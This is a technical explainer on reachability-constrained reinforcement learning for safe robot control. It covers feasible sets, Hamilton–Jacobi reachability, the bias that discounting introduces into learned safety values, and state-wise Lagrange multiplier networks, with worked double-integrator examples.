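# Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning with multiplier networks

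## Safe states, feasible states and constrained reinforcement learning

Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a controller, usually for a robot or a vehicle, to earn as much reward as possible without ever breaking a safety condition, from any starting state where that is possible. It combines constrained reinforcement learning, which provides ways to trade reward against a constraint, with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that provides a way to identify states from which a violation can no longer be avoided. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) joined the two in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, in a method they call RCRL. Only the finished policy is meant to satisfy the condition. The learner still breaks it during training, which Yu and colleagues list as one of the method's limitations.

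### Policies, returns and values

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action moves the system from one state to the next, and a reward for every step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written $\pi$, maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action.

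Running a policy from a starting state $s_0$ produces a trajectory $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ and a reward $r_t$ at each step. The return is the discounted sum of those rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts a little over a third as much as the same reward now.

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect when the policy starts from state $s$. When the dynamics and the policy are both deterministic, it satisfies

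$$V^\pi(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma V^\pi(s'),$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. This recursion is what makes values learnable from single steps. A neural network's current guess at $s'$, discounted and added to the reward just received, gives a target for its guess at $s$, so nobody has to wait for the trajectory to end.

Most of the methods here use an actor-critic scheme, which trains two networks together. The critic estimates values, usually $Q(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. The actor is the policy, and each update shifts it towards actions with higher estimates from the critic.

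### One budget and one multiplier

Reward alone gives no reason to avoid a collision unless somebody writes the collision into the reward, and then somebody has to guess how many points a collision is worth. The usual alternative is the constrained Markov decision process, which attaches a separate cost to each step and puts an upper limit, the cost budget $\eta$, on the expected total:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}[V^\pi(s)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}[V_c^\pi(s)] \le \eta.$$

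Here $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $V_c^\pi(s)$ is the cost value function, the expected discounted sum of future costs from $s$. Yu and colleagues set the cost to 1 in any state that violates the constraint and 0 elsewhere.

The common way to solve such a problem is to fold the constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, a non-negative number $\lambda$ that acts as a price on cost. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return and $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected total cost. The problem then takes the form that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, give it:

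$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ \big[-J(\pi) + \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - \eta)\big].$$

A solution is a saddle point, a pair $(\pi, \lambda)$ at which no change of policy lowers the Lagrangian and no change of $\lambda$ raises it. Training searches for one by alternating between two updates. The policy takes steps that lower the Lagrangian with $\lambda$ held fixed, and then $\lambda$ is updated by $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - \eta)$, with negative values set to zero. Suppose the cost limit $\eta$ is 10, the step size $\alpha$ is 0.05 and the current policy has a cost of 14. Then $\lambda$ rises by 0.2. If the next policy has a cost of 6, $\lambda$ falls by 0.2. It can settle at zero, if the constraint is not binding, or at a positive value where the policy's cost equals the limit.

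In practice the multiplier often fails to settle, even when there is only one to adjust. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to delay: the multiplier responds to violations that have already happened, so it stays too low for a while and then overshoots, and training swings between policies that are too risky and policies that are too cautious.

A single multiplier also gives constraint violations the same weight in every state. The constraint limits an average over starting states and over time, so a car can satisfy it and still hit something. Removing the average requires defining safety for each state separately.

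### Safe now and safe for good

The definition starts from a constraint function $h$, which gives every state a number that is at most 0 when the state satisfies the safety condition and above 0 when it violates it. For a drone that must fly between heights of 0.5 and 1.5, Yu and colleagues use $h = \max\{0.5 - z,\ z - 1.5\}$, where $z$ is the height. The value is −0.5 at $z = 1$, where the drone is 0.5 from either limit, and 0.2 at $z = 1.7$, where it is 0.2 too high.

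Sign conventions vary across this literature. Much of control theory treats positive $h$ as safe. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) uses a non-negative version, here called the violation loss, which is 0 at every safe state and so does not measure the safety margin.

The safe set is the set of states with $h(s) \le 0$. (Yu and colleagues' formal definition uses a strict inequality, but their text counts $h(s) = 0$ as safe.) Membership depends only on whether the state violates the constraint now. A car travelling at 120 km/h two metres from a wall is in the safe set because it has not yet hit the wall.

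What one actually wants is persistent safety: $h(s_t) \le 0$ now and at every later step. Whether a state has it depends on the policy, so each policy has its own feasible set,

$$\mathcal{S}_f^\pi = \{\, s : h(s_t) \le 0 \text{ for all } t \ge 0,\ \text{starting from } s \text{ and following } \pi \,\}.$$

The largest feasible set $\mathcal{S}_f$ contains every state from which at least one policy is persistently safe. It depends only on the system and its constraint, so training cannot enlarge it. The feasible set of any policy lies inside $\mathcal{S}_f$, which lies inside the safe set. From a state that is safe now but outside $\mathcal{S}_f$, every policy eventually violates the constraint. A state inside $\mathcal{S}_f$ but outside a given policy's feasible set can be kept safe, but only by a different policy.

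### The double integrator by hand

Yu and colleagues use the double integrator as their first test because it is simple enough to work out completely with school mechanics. It is a point on a line with position $x$ and speed $v$. The action is the point's acceleration, between −0.5 and 0.5. The constraint keeps both position and speed within ±5, so the constraint function is $h = \max\{|x|, |v|\} - 5$.

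Braking at rate $a$ from speed $v$ takes a distance of $v^2/(2a)$, which is $v^2$ when $a = 0.5$. A point moving right at position $x$ has $5 - x$ units of room, so it is feasible when $v^2 \le 5 - x$. The mirror-image condition applies to a point moving left.

At position 2 and speed 2, both numbers are well within ±5 and $h$ is −3, but the point needs 4 units to stop and has only 3. Even if it brakes fully from the start, it crosses the limit two seconds later at speed 1 and comes to rest at position 6. From position 1 at the same speed, it has the 4 units it needs and can stop exactly at the limit. This state is just feasible, and only immediate full braking keeps it so. At position 0 and speed 1, the point needs 1 unit and has 5, so for the moment it can take whatever action earns the most reward. Yu and colleagues build on this difference between states on the boundary of the feasible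 set, where safety determines the action, and states inside it, where it does not.

The same formula gives the feasible sets of particular policies. A policy that brakes at 0.25 until it stops and then stays put needs $2v^2$ units of distance. From position 1 and speed 2 it needs 8 units, so the state lies outside this policy's feasible set, although it lies inside the largest one. A policy that always accelerates to the right has no feasible states.

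The safe set is a square of area 100, while the largest feasible set, the region between two parabolas, has an area of about 42. Even in this very simple system, more than half of the safe states lead to a constraint violation whatever the controller does. The speed limit doesn't affect the feasible set, because the fastest feasible speed with the full 10 units of track ahead is $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2.

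*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) motivates its work with an emergency-braking task that has the same geometry. The car can decelerate at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second.

### What Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes

For systems without a formula for the stopping distance, control theory has a general procedure called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It starts from the states known to be unsafe and works backwards in time, collecting every state from which the system ends up in an unsafe state despite the best available control. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) sets this up as a game between two players, one steering away from the unsafe states and the other, which represents wind or another vehicle, steering towards them. To make the game tractable, the method replaces the yes-or-no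 question of whether the system reaches an unsafe state with a number, such as the signed distance to the unsafe states. The best achievable value of that number obeys a partial differential equation, and its sign at a state shows whether the system ends up unsafe from there. With no disturbance and an unlimited horizon, the states that were not collected form the largest feasible set.

The usual solution method stores the value at every point of a grid over the state space, so the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solve a four-dimensional problem with 51 points per axis, about 6.8 million cells, in 0.22 seconds on a single workstation GPU, but they say that the exponential scaling has not changed. Six dimensions at the same resolution would mean about 17.6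 billion cells. One copy of the values in single precision would take 70 gigabytes, but the GPU has only 20. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, give six dimensions as the most that grid methods have handled in deployment. Some robots in the standard safety benchmarks sense their surroundings through 76 numbers, and a grid over those at the same resolution would have more than $10^{129}$ cells.

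Splitting a system into smaller subsystems raises the limit when the structure allows it. The procedure also requires the equations of motion, which a reinforcement learner typically does not have.

### Barrier functions and safety indices

A cheaper route is to write down a function by hand that marks out states known to be controllable, and to keep the system inside it. The best-known kind is the control barrier function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define it by a condition on its rate of change. Turned to the sign convention used here, the condition asks that at every state some action achieve

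$$\dot h \le \alpha(-h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The system may drift towards the limit, but the permitted rate shrinks with the margin and reaches zero at the limit itself. Some older conditions did not allow $h$ to rise at all, which ruled out a great deal of harmless movement.

In this theory, the marked-out set need not be small. Ames and colleagues prove that if some controller can keep a system inside a given compact set with a well-behaved boundary, then the function describing that set is a barrier function on it. But someone has to find the function first, and Ganai, Gong and colleagues write that there is no systematic way to do so for general nonlinear systems.

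On the double integrator, a poorly chosen $\alpha$ can admit infeasible states or exclude feasible ones. The simplest choice, $\alpha(r) = \mu r$, gives the rule $\dot h + \mu h \le 0$, which Yu and colleagues use as a baseline. If $d$ is the distance left before the right-hand limit, the rule becomes $v \le \mu d$. Its boundary is a straight line, while the true boundary is the curve $v = \sqrt{d}$. With $\mu = 0.5$, the rule admits position −3 at speed 4, where stopping takes 16 units and only 8 are left. With $\mu = 0.2$, the acceleration limit is enough to enforce the rule everywhere, but the rule caps the speed at 0.8 at position 1, where 2 would be safe. Applied to both position limits, this stricter rule keeps an area of 20 out of the available 42, so a designer who errs on the side of safety loses about half of the feasible set and any reward available there.

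A safety index has more parameters to adjust. In the version that Yu and colleagues test, it is

$$\varphi(s) = \sigma - (-h(s))^n + k\,\dot h(s),$$

with $\sigma$, $n$ and $k$ chosen by hand. Whenever $\varphi$ is positive the next step must reduce it by a fixed amount or bring it down to zero, and once it is at or below zero it must stay there. For the double integrator the choice $\sigma = 0$, $n = \tfrac12$, $k = 1$ gives $v \le \sqrt{d}$, which is exactly right, while $n = 1$ gives the straight line again. But the only reason to pick $n = \tfrac12$ is that one has already worked out the stopping distance. For a legged robot with a dozen motors nobody has.

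### From the safest policy to the best safe policy

Reinforcement learning offered a way to find the set without a grid or a guess at its shape. In *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) added a discount factor to the reachability recursion so that standard learning algorithms could solve it from sampled experience. They checked the results against analytic and numerical solutions and tested the method on simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) still builds on this idea. However, the method yields the safest policy, which keeps the worst future value of $h$ as low as possible at all times and doesn't take any task into account. On the double integrator, such a policy brakes even when it doesn't need to.

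One remedy was to train a second policy for the task and switch to the safe one near danger. Ma and colleagues proposed another, which used ordinary cumulative costs but required the cost value function to stay within its limit at each feasible starting state separately. This constraint needs a separate multiplier for every state, so they used a neural network, the multiplier network, to compute them. Because the constraint still applied to a sum of costs, a state could count as feasible by their definition and yet lead to a violation if the limit was above zero.

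Yu and colleagues combined the two ideas a year later in RCRL. It keeps the multiplier network but replaces the cumulative cost with the reachability quantity, the worst value of $h$ along the future trajectory, so that a single policy is optimized for reward while respecting the largest feasible set. RCRL assumes that both the system and the policy are deterministic. Three of its four authors, Haitong Ma, Shengbo Eben Li and Jianyu Chen, had also worked on the 2021 method.

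In 2023, Ganai, Gong and colleagues set out to remove that assumption. Under random dynamics, a state is seldom strictly feasible or infeasible, because almost any policy may violate the constraints by chance. Their method, RESPO, therefore estimates the probability of a violation. They also object that RCRL, when started outside the feasible set, is not guaranteed to return to it, even when a return is possible. Multiplier networks are still used but are hard to train. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues, again including Li, described training them stably as an open problem and proposed a remedy.

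## Learning the safety value function

Whether a state belongs to a policy's feasible set depends on every step that follows it. RCRL reduces all of those steps to one number, the largest value of $h$ that the trajectory ever reaches. The safety value function of a policy $\pi$ is

$$V_h^\pi(s) = \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t), \qquad \text{starting from } s_0 = s \text{ and following } \pi.$$

If the largest value is at most 0, so are all the others. The feasible set of $\pi$ is therefore the set of states with $V_h^\pi(s) \le 0$. The optimal safety value, $V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi V_h^\pi(s)$, is the lowest value that any policy can achieve from $s$, and the states where it is at most 0 form the largest feasible set.

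On the double integrator, both safety value functions can be computed from stopping distances. The optimal value is 1 at position 2 and speed 2, where even full braking ends one unit past the limit. It is 0 at position 1 and speed 2, where full braking stops the point exactly at the limit. A policy that brakes at only 0.25 overshoots the limit by 4 units from that second state, so its safety value there is 4. A positive $V_h^\pi$ can therefore mean either that no policy can stay safe from that state or that $\pi$ fails where a better policy would stay safe.

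### From the whole trajectory to one step

A learner that had to watch each trajectory to its end would never finish, since persistent safety has no end. The way out is a recursion. Separate the first term of the maximum from the rest:

$$V_h^\pi(s) = \max\Big\{h(s_0),\ \max_{t \ge 1} h(s_t)\Big\}.$$

The states $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are exactly the trajectory that $\pi$ produces from $s' = s_1$, because the next action depends only on the current state. The inner maximum is therefore the safety value of $s'$, which gives

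$$V_h^\pi(s) = \max\{h(s),\ V_h^\pi(s')\}.$$

Yu and colleagues call this the self-consistency condition. For example, one second of full braking takes the point from position 2 and speed 2 to position 3.75 and speed 1.5. The constraint function rises from −3 to −1.25, but the point still comes to rest at position 6, so the safety value is 1 in both states. The condition holds because $\max\{-3, 1\} = 1$.

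It follows that $V_h^\pi(s') \le V_h^\pi(s)$, so the safety value never rises along the policy's trajectory. A trajectory that starts in the policy's feasible set therefore stays there.

The same maximum is also a problem when the state already violates the constraint. If the point starts at rest at position 6, where $h = 1$, a policy that accelerates back at 0.5 and one that accelerates back at 0.1 both have a safety value of 1, because the largest violation is at the start and no action can undo it. The safety value therefore does not favor the faster return. This is one reason for the criticism that RCRL does not guarantee a return to the feasible set.

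The recursion that Fisac and colleagues had used looks almost the same:

$$V_h^*(s) = \max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_{a} V_h^*(s')\Big\}.$$

This is the safety Bellman equation. It uses the action with the lowest safety value instead of the policy's action, so its solution is the optimal value and the corresponding policy is the purely safe one. That policy brakes even at position 0 and speed 1, because $h$ is already −4 there and only immediate full braking keeps it from rising above −4 later. The self-consistency condition uses the action of a policy that is also trained to maximize reward, and the critic evaluates that policy. The critic therefore doesn't learn $V_h^*$ directly, and reaches it only if training makes the policy itself safe wherever safety is possible.

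### Why the recursion needs a discount

The self-consistency condition does not have a unique solution. If $h$ never exceeds 1, any constant $V \geq 1$ satisfies it. For example, $V = 3$ at every state is a solution because $\max\{h(s), 3\} = 3$. Training a network to satisfy this condition alone therefore need not correct estimates that start too high.

Fisac and colleagues solved this with a discount, and RCRL uses the policy version of their target:

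$$(\mathcal{T}V)(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\ V(s')\}.$$

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$ the episode ends at the current state, and the value is $h$ at that state.

The operator $\mathcal{T}$ is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two candidate value functions closer together. The proof needs one fact about numbers, $|\max\{a,b\} - \max\{a,c\}| \le |b-c|$. Take two functions $V$ and $W$. The terms $(1-\gamma)h(s)$ cancel, so

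$$|(\mathcal{T}V)(s) - (\mathcal{T}W)(s)| = \gamma\,\big|\max\{h(s),V(s')\} - \max\{h(s),W(s')\}\big| \le \gamma\,|V(s') - W(s')|.$$

The right-hand side is at most $\gamma$ times the largest gap between $V$ and $W$ at any state. Applying $\mathcal{T}$ to all states therefore multiplies the largest gap by at most $\gamma$, so repeated application converges to the same fixed point from any starting function. The constant solution also no longer satisfies the equation, because $(1-\gamma)h(s) + 3\gamma$ is less than 3.

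The lemma guarantees convergence to the fixed point of the discounted operator. Yu and colleagues then equate that fixed point with the policy's undiscounted safety value, but this step is invalid for every $\gamma$ below 1.

### What the discount gets wrong

Take a trajectory on which $h = -1$ for the next $n$ steps and $h = +1$ from then on, whatever the controller does. The true safety value is 1 throughout. At the first violating state the discounted value is also 1. One step earlier it is

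$$(1-\gamma)(-1) + \gamma \cdot 1 = 2\gamma - 1.$$

Write $V_k$ for the discounted value $k$ steps before the violation. As long as the constraint still holds, $V_k = -(1-\gamma) + \gamma V_{k-1}$, which is the same as $V_k + 1 = \gamma\,(V_{k-1} + 1)$. Since $V_0 + 1 = 2$, the result is

$$V_n = 2\gamma^n - 1.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is 0.81 ten steps ahead of the violation, 0.21 at fifty steps and just below zero at 69. From 69 steps on, a perfectly trained critic labels a doomed state feasible. At $\gamma = 0.999$ the figure is 693. (The violation needn't last. If it takes up a single step and $h$ then returns to −1 for good, the value at that step is still 1 and the arithmetic is unchanged.)

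The crossover comes at the $n$ for which $\gamma^n = \tfrac12$. The contraction lemma guarantees that an error halves within the same number of sweeps, so if the horizon is ten times longer, the guarantee allows ten times as many sweeps.

The error always makes a state look safer than it is. The target replaces part of the maximum with the present $h$, which can't be larger than the maximum, so the discounted value never exceeds the true one. A feasible state is therefore always labelled feasible, but an infeasible one may be wrongly labelled feasible too. By contrast, Hsu and colleagues prove that the discounted set is always too small in their problem, where a system has to reach a goal without failing on the way. The results differ because an episode that ends early counts as a success if the system only has to avoid failure, but as a failure if it has to reach a goal.

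With other margins, say $h = -a$ before the violation and $h = +b$ after it, the same steps give

$$V_n = -a + (a+b)\gamma^n,$$

and the critic labels the state feasible once $n \ge \ln(1 + b/a)\,/\,\ln(1/\gamma)$. The table gives the first such $n$.

| $\gamma$ | $b/a = 0.1$ | $b/a = 1$ | $b/a = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 69 | 239 |
| 0.999 | 96 | 693 | 2,397 |
| 0.9999 | 954 | 6,932 | 23,978 |

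Whether a state is labeled safe depends on the size of any later violation relative to the safety margin before it. Rescaling $h$ therefore leaves the labels unchanged, though it does change how the safety term weighs against reward. A shallow violation after a long stretch of comfortable safety is the hardest to detect. Every violation just outside the true boundary is shallow, so the learned boundary tends to lie outside the true one for any $\gamma$ below 1.

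How far the learned boundary lies outside the true one also depends on the controller's time step. Suppose the point brakes fully from position 2 and speed 2 and then stays put, with $\gamma = 0.99$. At ten steps per second, the discounted value of the starting state is about 0.50, which is half the true value but has the right sign. At a hundred steps per second, the same motion gives about −1.50, so the critic wrongly classifies the state as feasible. At speed 2 the true boundary is at position 1, but the learned boundary lies near 1.5 with ten steps per second and near 3.5 with a hundred. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 for the faster controller brings the value back to about 0.51. It makes sense to choose the discount horizon in seconds, based on the longest delay between the point of no return and the violation, and then convert it to a per-step $\gamma$.

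On the double integrator, that delay is short when a violation is unavoidable, because a point that cannot stop in time crosses the limit within about 6.3 seconds. But RCRL's critic evaluates the current policy, which can take much longer to cause a violation that was avoidable. For example, if the policy lets the point drift towards the limit at a speed of 0.01, the point may take several minutes to cross it.

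### Annealing and correcting the discount

The obvious remedy is a discount factor very close to 1, but the slower contraction makes this expensive. Hsu and colleagues report that when they started at 0.99, convergence became extremely slow and their network could not learn the value function well. Their remedy is to start low and raise $\gamma$ in stages:

$$\gamma = \min\{1 - 0.2 \times 0.5^{\lfloor 20x/T \rfloor},\ 0.999999\},$$

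where $x$ is the number of updates so far and $T$ the total. Training starts at 0.8, and the gap to 1 halves after every twentieth of the run, so that $\gamma$ passes 0.99 a quarter of the way through. With equal margins, the critic's horizon grows from 3 steps to almost 700,000. The early stages give the later ones a good starting point, which matters more as contraction slows. The schedule isn't always necessary, though: in a two-dimensional comparison the same researchers hold $\gamma$ at 0.9999 from the start.

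Yu and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.99 for all their experiments, without a schedule. Episodes last 360 steps in their drone task and 1,000 in their navigation tasks. The discounting may not have hurt their drone results, since a drone that is about to leave its corridor usually does so within a few dozen steps. For the navigation tasks, they use a version of the algorithm that collects whole episodes and fits the safety value to the largest $h$ that occurred, with no discount. This removes the bias from discounting, but the fitted value doesn't account for anything that would have happened after the episode's last step.

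A safety margin is another common precaution. The robot filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* still trains on Fisac and colleagues' target, with the signs reversed, and accepts an action only if its learned value exceeds a positive threshold. The threshold is meant to absorb learning errors, and it would absorb some discount bias too. But a single threshold fits badly because the bias varies between states. On the double integrator at ten steps per second, the discount lowers the value by 0.50 when the point brakes from speed 2 and by only 0.07 when it brakes from speed 1. A margin large enough for the first case rejects feasible states in the second.

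Other work changes the discounted problem itself. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, proposed an alternative that also has a unique fixed point. According to Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, it recovers the exact set only as the discounting vanishes. They replace the maximum with the sum of a running cost that is zero outside the set of interest and has a fixed sign inside it. For safety, this cost is zero in every safe state and positive in every violating one. Discounting shrinks a positive cost but never makes it zero, so the total is zero exactly when the system avoids violations, at any discount. They prove this in continuous time for deterministic systems and check the learned values against a numerical solver on a classical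 benchmark.

*Computing Sound and Accurate Upper and Lower Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2025) stays closer to the original problem. It defines a discounted value whose sign identifies exactly the states from which failure is unavoidable, proves that the corresponding operator is a contraction, and computes upper and lower bounds on the value over a grid.

A discount can preserve signs if each future $h(s_t)$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ before taking the maximum. The recursion becomes $V(s) = \max\{h(s), \gamma V(s')\}$, which is a contraction by the same argument as before. A violation of depth $b$ that begins $n$ steps ahead contributes $b\gamma^n$, which is always positive. However, every persistently safe state now has a value of exactly 0, because the discounted terms shrink to 0 in the distant future. The violation loss, which RESPO uses, has the same property even with the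 ordinary target. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation of depth 1 that is 459 steps away has a value just under 0.01, and a network with errors of that size can't distinguish it from permanent safety. Exact signs are useful on a grid with proven bounds, but for a neural critic they mostly replace a bias with a precision problem.

### Designing the constraint function

The true feasible set depends only on the sign of $h$, so two constraint functions with the same sign in every state have the same feasible set even if their values differ. The set a network learns from finite data also depends on the values of $h$.

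A 0/1 cost is the least informative choice because every trajectory without a violation produces only zeros, whether it missed the obstacle by ten metres or by a centimetre. A signed $h$ distinguishes the two, so the learner gets information about danger before any collision. It also gives the policy a gradient to follow, since an action that turns a near miss into a wide one lowers the safety value.

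Hsu and colleagues compared the two kinds of signal on a particle that moves steadily upwards and can only steer sideways, past obstacles and into a target box. One learner used signed distances to the obstacles and the target. The other minimized a sum of sparse costs: −1 for reaching the target, a penalty for hitting an obstacle and zero elsewhere. The second learner did reasonably well with a penalty of 1 but converged much more slowly with a penalty of 0.1. Even its successful trajectories often passed close to the obstacles, and it failed to steer around two thin obstacles that blocked the middle of the course. Hsu and colleagues suspect that the abrupt jump in value at the top edge of the obstacles kept the cost from spreading to the states below. The comparison is confounded because the second learner used a discount factor of 0.95 and the first used 0.9999, and a low discount factor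 would itself keep information from spreading.

Despite the better signals, the learned values were unreliable in the larger tests. With a simple model of a car, the network predicted success where its own policy then failed at rates of 6.6% and 7.9%, depending on how tightly the car could turn. On a lunar lander with six state variables, the rate was 20%. In theory, the discounted value errs only towards caution for this kind of problem, so these false predictions of success come from the network's approximation error.

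Where there are several constraints, $h$ can be the maximum of their separate margins, as in the drone's two height limits. These margins may have different units. The double integrator's $\max\{|x|,|v|\} - 5$, for example, compares a distance with a speed. This does not affect the true feasible set, but a badly scaled component can dominate the maximum and hide the gradient of the one that matters. Given the ratio $b/a$, it may also help to clip $h$ from below, for example at −0.1, so that a long safe stretch does not outweigh a later violation. For a violation of depth 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, changing the margin from −1 to −0.1 extends the horizon from 69 steps to 239. However, clipping gives all states with more than 0.1 to spare the same value of $h$.

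Sometimes no distance is available, as when a robot must not spill a drink or topple a stack. For such cases, *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* describes asking a vision-language model whether an image shows a failure and mapping the answer to a negative or positive constant. If the constants have equal magnitude, this is the −1 and +1 case from the worked example, so the 69-step limit applies at $\gamma = 0.99$ even if every label is correct.

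Yu and colleagues also point out that $h$ can encode a cumulative limit. If the state includes the remaining budget, setting $h$ to the negative of that budget makes the safety value positive exactly when the system will exceed the limit.

### When the next state is random

All of this assumed that a state and a policy determine one trajectory. If the next state is random, the recursion needs an expectation, and there are two places to put it:

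$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{h(s), V(s')\}\big] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max\{h(s),\ \mathbb{E}[V(s')]\}.$$

When transitions are random, $\mathbb{E}[\max\{h(s), V(s')\}]$ and $\max\{h(s), \mathbb{E}[V(s')]\}$ can differ, where $V(s')$ is the safety value of the next state. Suppose $h(s) = -0.5$, and the system moves with probability 0.9 to a state where $h$ stays at $-1$ forever and with probability 0.1 to one where $h$ stays at $+1$. The first expression equals $0.9 \times (-0.5) + 0.1 \times 1 = -0.35$. The second equals $\max\{-0.5, -0.8\} = -0.5$, the same as if the risk did not exist. The first is never smaller than the second because the maximum is a convex function.

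Yu and colleagues put the expectation outside the maximum in RCRL's training target but inside it in the operator of their contraction lemma. The two versions are equal when both the dynamics and the policy are deterministic. Both are contractions, since the same inequality holds for each, but under random transitions they converge to different values. A critic that learns from sampled transitions estimates the version with the expectation outside, because it takes the maximum for each sample and the regression then averages the results. Even RCRL's own experiments involve some randomness, since Yu and colleagues train a Gaussian policy so that it explores, though they use only its mean for evaluation.

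Neither expression defines safety satisfactorily for a random system. Both are negative in the example, so a state with a one-in-ten chance of permanent failure counts as feasible. Averaging safety values lets a comfortable margin in the likely case offset a violation in the unlikely one, so RESPO estimates the probability of a violation instead.

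## Stating the constraint for every state and attaching a multiplier network

With a learned safety value, one can check which states a policy keeps safe. To train a better policy, Yu and colleagues turn that value into a constraint, assuming deterministic dynamics. Write $\mathcal S_0$ for the possible starting states, those with $d_0(s) > 0$. The RCRL problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\big[V^\pi(s)\,\mathbb 1_{s\in\mathcal S_f} - V_h^\pi(s)\,\mathbb 1_{s\notin\mathcal S_f}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_h^\pi(s) \le 0 \ \text{ for all } s \in \mathcal S_f \cap \mathcal S_0.$$

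The indicator $\mathbb 1$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. If a starting state is inside the largest feasible set, the objective includes its return, and the policy must be persistently safe when started there. If a starting state is outside the set, every policy eventually violates the constraint, so the objective leaves out the return and includes only the size of the worst violation.

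Returns and safety values can be added here despite their different units, because a single policy can achieve both the best safe return inside $\mathcal S_f$ and the smallest violation outside it, however the two are weighted. A policy that meets the constraints never leaves $\mathcal S_f$ after starting inside it, so its actions outside the set don't affect returns from states inside it. A trajectory that starts outside must violate the constraint before it can enter the set, since otherwise its starting state would have been feasible. If it then stays safe, the maximum of $h$ doesn't change.

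### A price for each state

The constraint is really a family of constraints, one for each feasible starting state, and each needs its own multiplier. A problem with a single decision is enough to see why. Let the action $a$ lie between 0 and 2, let the reward value be $4a - a^2$, and let the safety value be $a - b$, where $b$ is the room that the state leaves. Reward alone favours $a = 2$. With a multiplier $\lambda$, the policy minimizes

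$$-(4a - a^2) + \lambda\,(a - b),$$

which gives $a = 2 - \lambda/2$, or 0 once $\lambda$ passes 4.

With $b = 3$, the action $a = 2$ leaves one unit to spare. A positive multiplier would multiply a negative number, so maximizing over $\lambda$ drives the multiplier to 0, and the policy takes the same action it would take without the constraint.

With $b = 1$, the policy has to stop at $a = 1$, where increasing $a$ would still add reward at a rate of $4 - 2a = 2$. Only $\lambda = 2$ exactly offsets that rate. If $\lambda$ is lower, the policy goes past $a = 1$ and $\lambda$ rises; if it is higher, the policy stops before $a = 1$ and $\lambda$ falls.

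With $b = -1$, no action is safe, because even $a = 0$ has a safety value of 1. The multiplier rises at every update and would grow forever without an upper limit. As it grows, the action shrinks, and from $\lambda = 4$ onwards the policy takes $a = 0$, which violates the constraint the least.

Now suppose the three states are equally likely starting points and share one multiplier. The policy then takes the same action in all three. Since $b$ averages 1, the averaged constraint is $a \le 1$, and the multiplier settles at 2.

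| $b$ | Own multiplier | Reward value | Safety value | Reward value, shared multiplier | Safety value, shared multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | upper limit | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The shared multiplier satisfies the averaged constraint exactly, but it reduces reward in the state that had slack and doubles the violation in the state that had no slack. Zhang and colleagues describe the same pattern in practice, where a uniform penalty makes the policy too cautious in safe regions and leaves it unsafe in hazardous ones.

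Ma and colleagues interpret the multiplier as an indicator of where a state lies: zero means inside the feasible region, a finite positive value means on its boundary, and infinity means outside. However, the state with $b = 1$ has a positive multiplier but isn't on the boundary of the largest feasible set, since $a = 0$ would keep it safe with a full unit to spare. The positive multiplier means that maximizing reward conflicts with the constraint at that state. With a different reward, the same state could have a multiplier of zero.

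### Getting the multipliers from a network

A continuous state space has infinitely many multipliers, so a table can't hold them. RCRL instead uses the multiplier network from Ma and colleagues' *Feasible Actor-Critic*. This network, $\lambda_\xi(s)$, has weights $\xi$ and outputs a multiplier for any state $s$.

Slightly earlier, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues at DeepMind had trained a network of state-dependent multipliers in *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), aiming for smoothness rather than safety. They minimized control effort subject to a lower bound on expected reward at every state the policy visits. The bound applies to every state because a walking robot can meet an average speed by alternating between moving too fast and too slowly. They also encountered states where the constraint is impossible to satisfy, such as when a pendulum is still swinging up.

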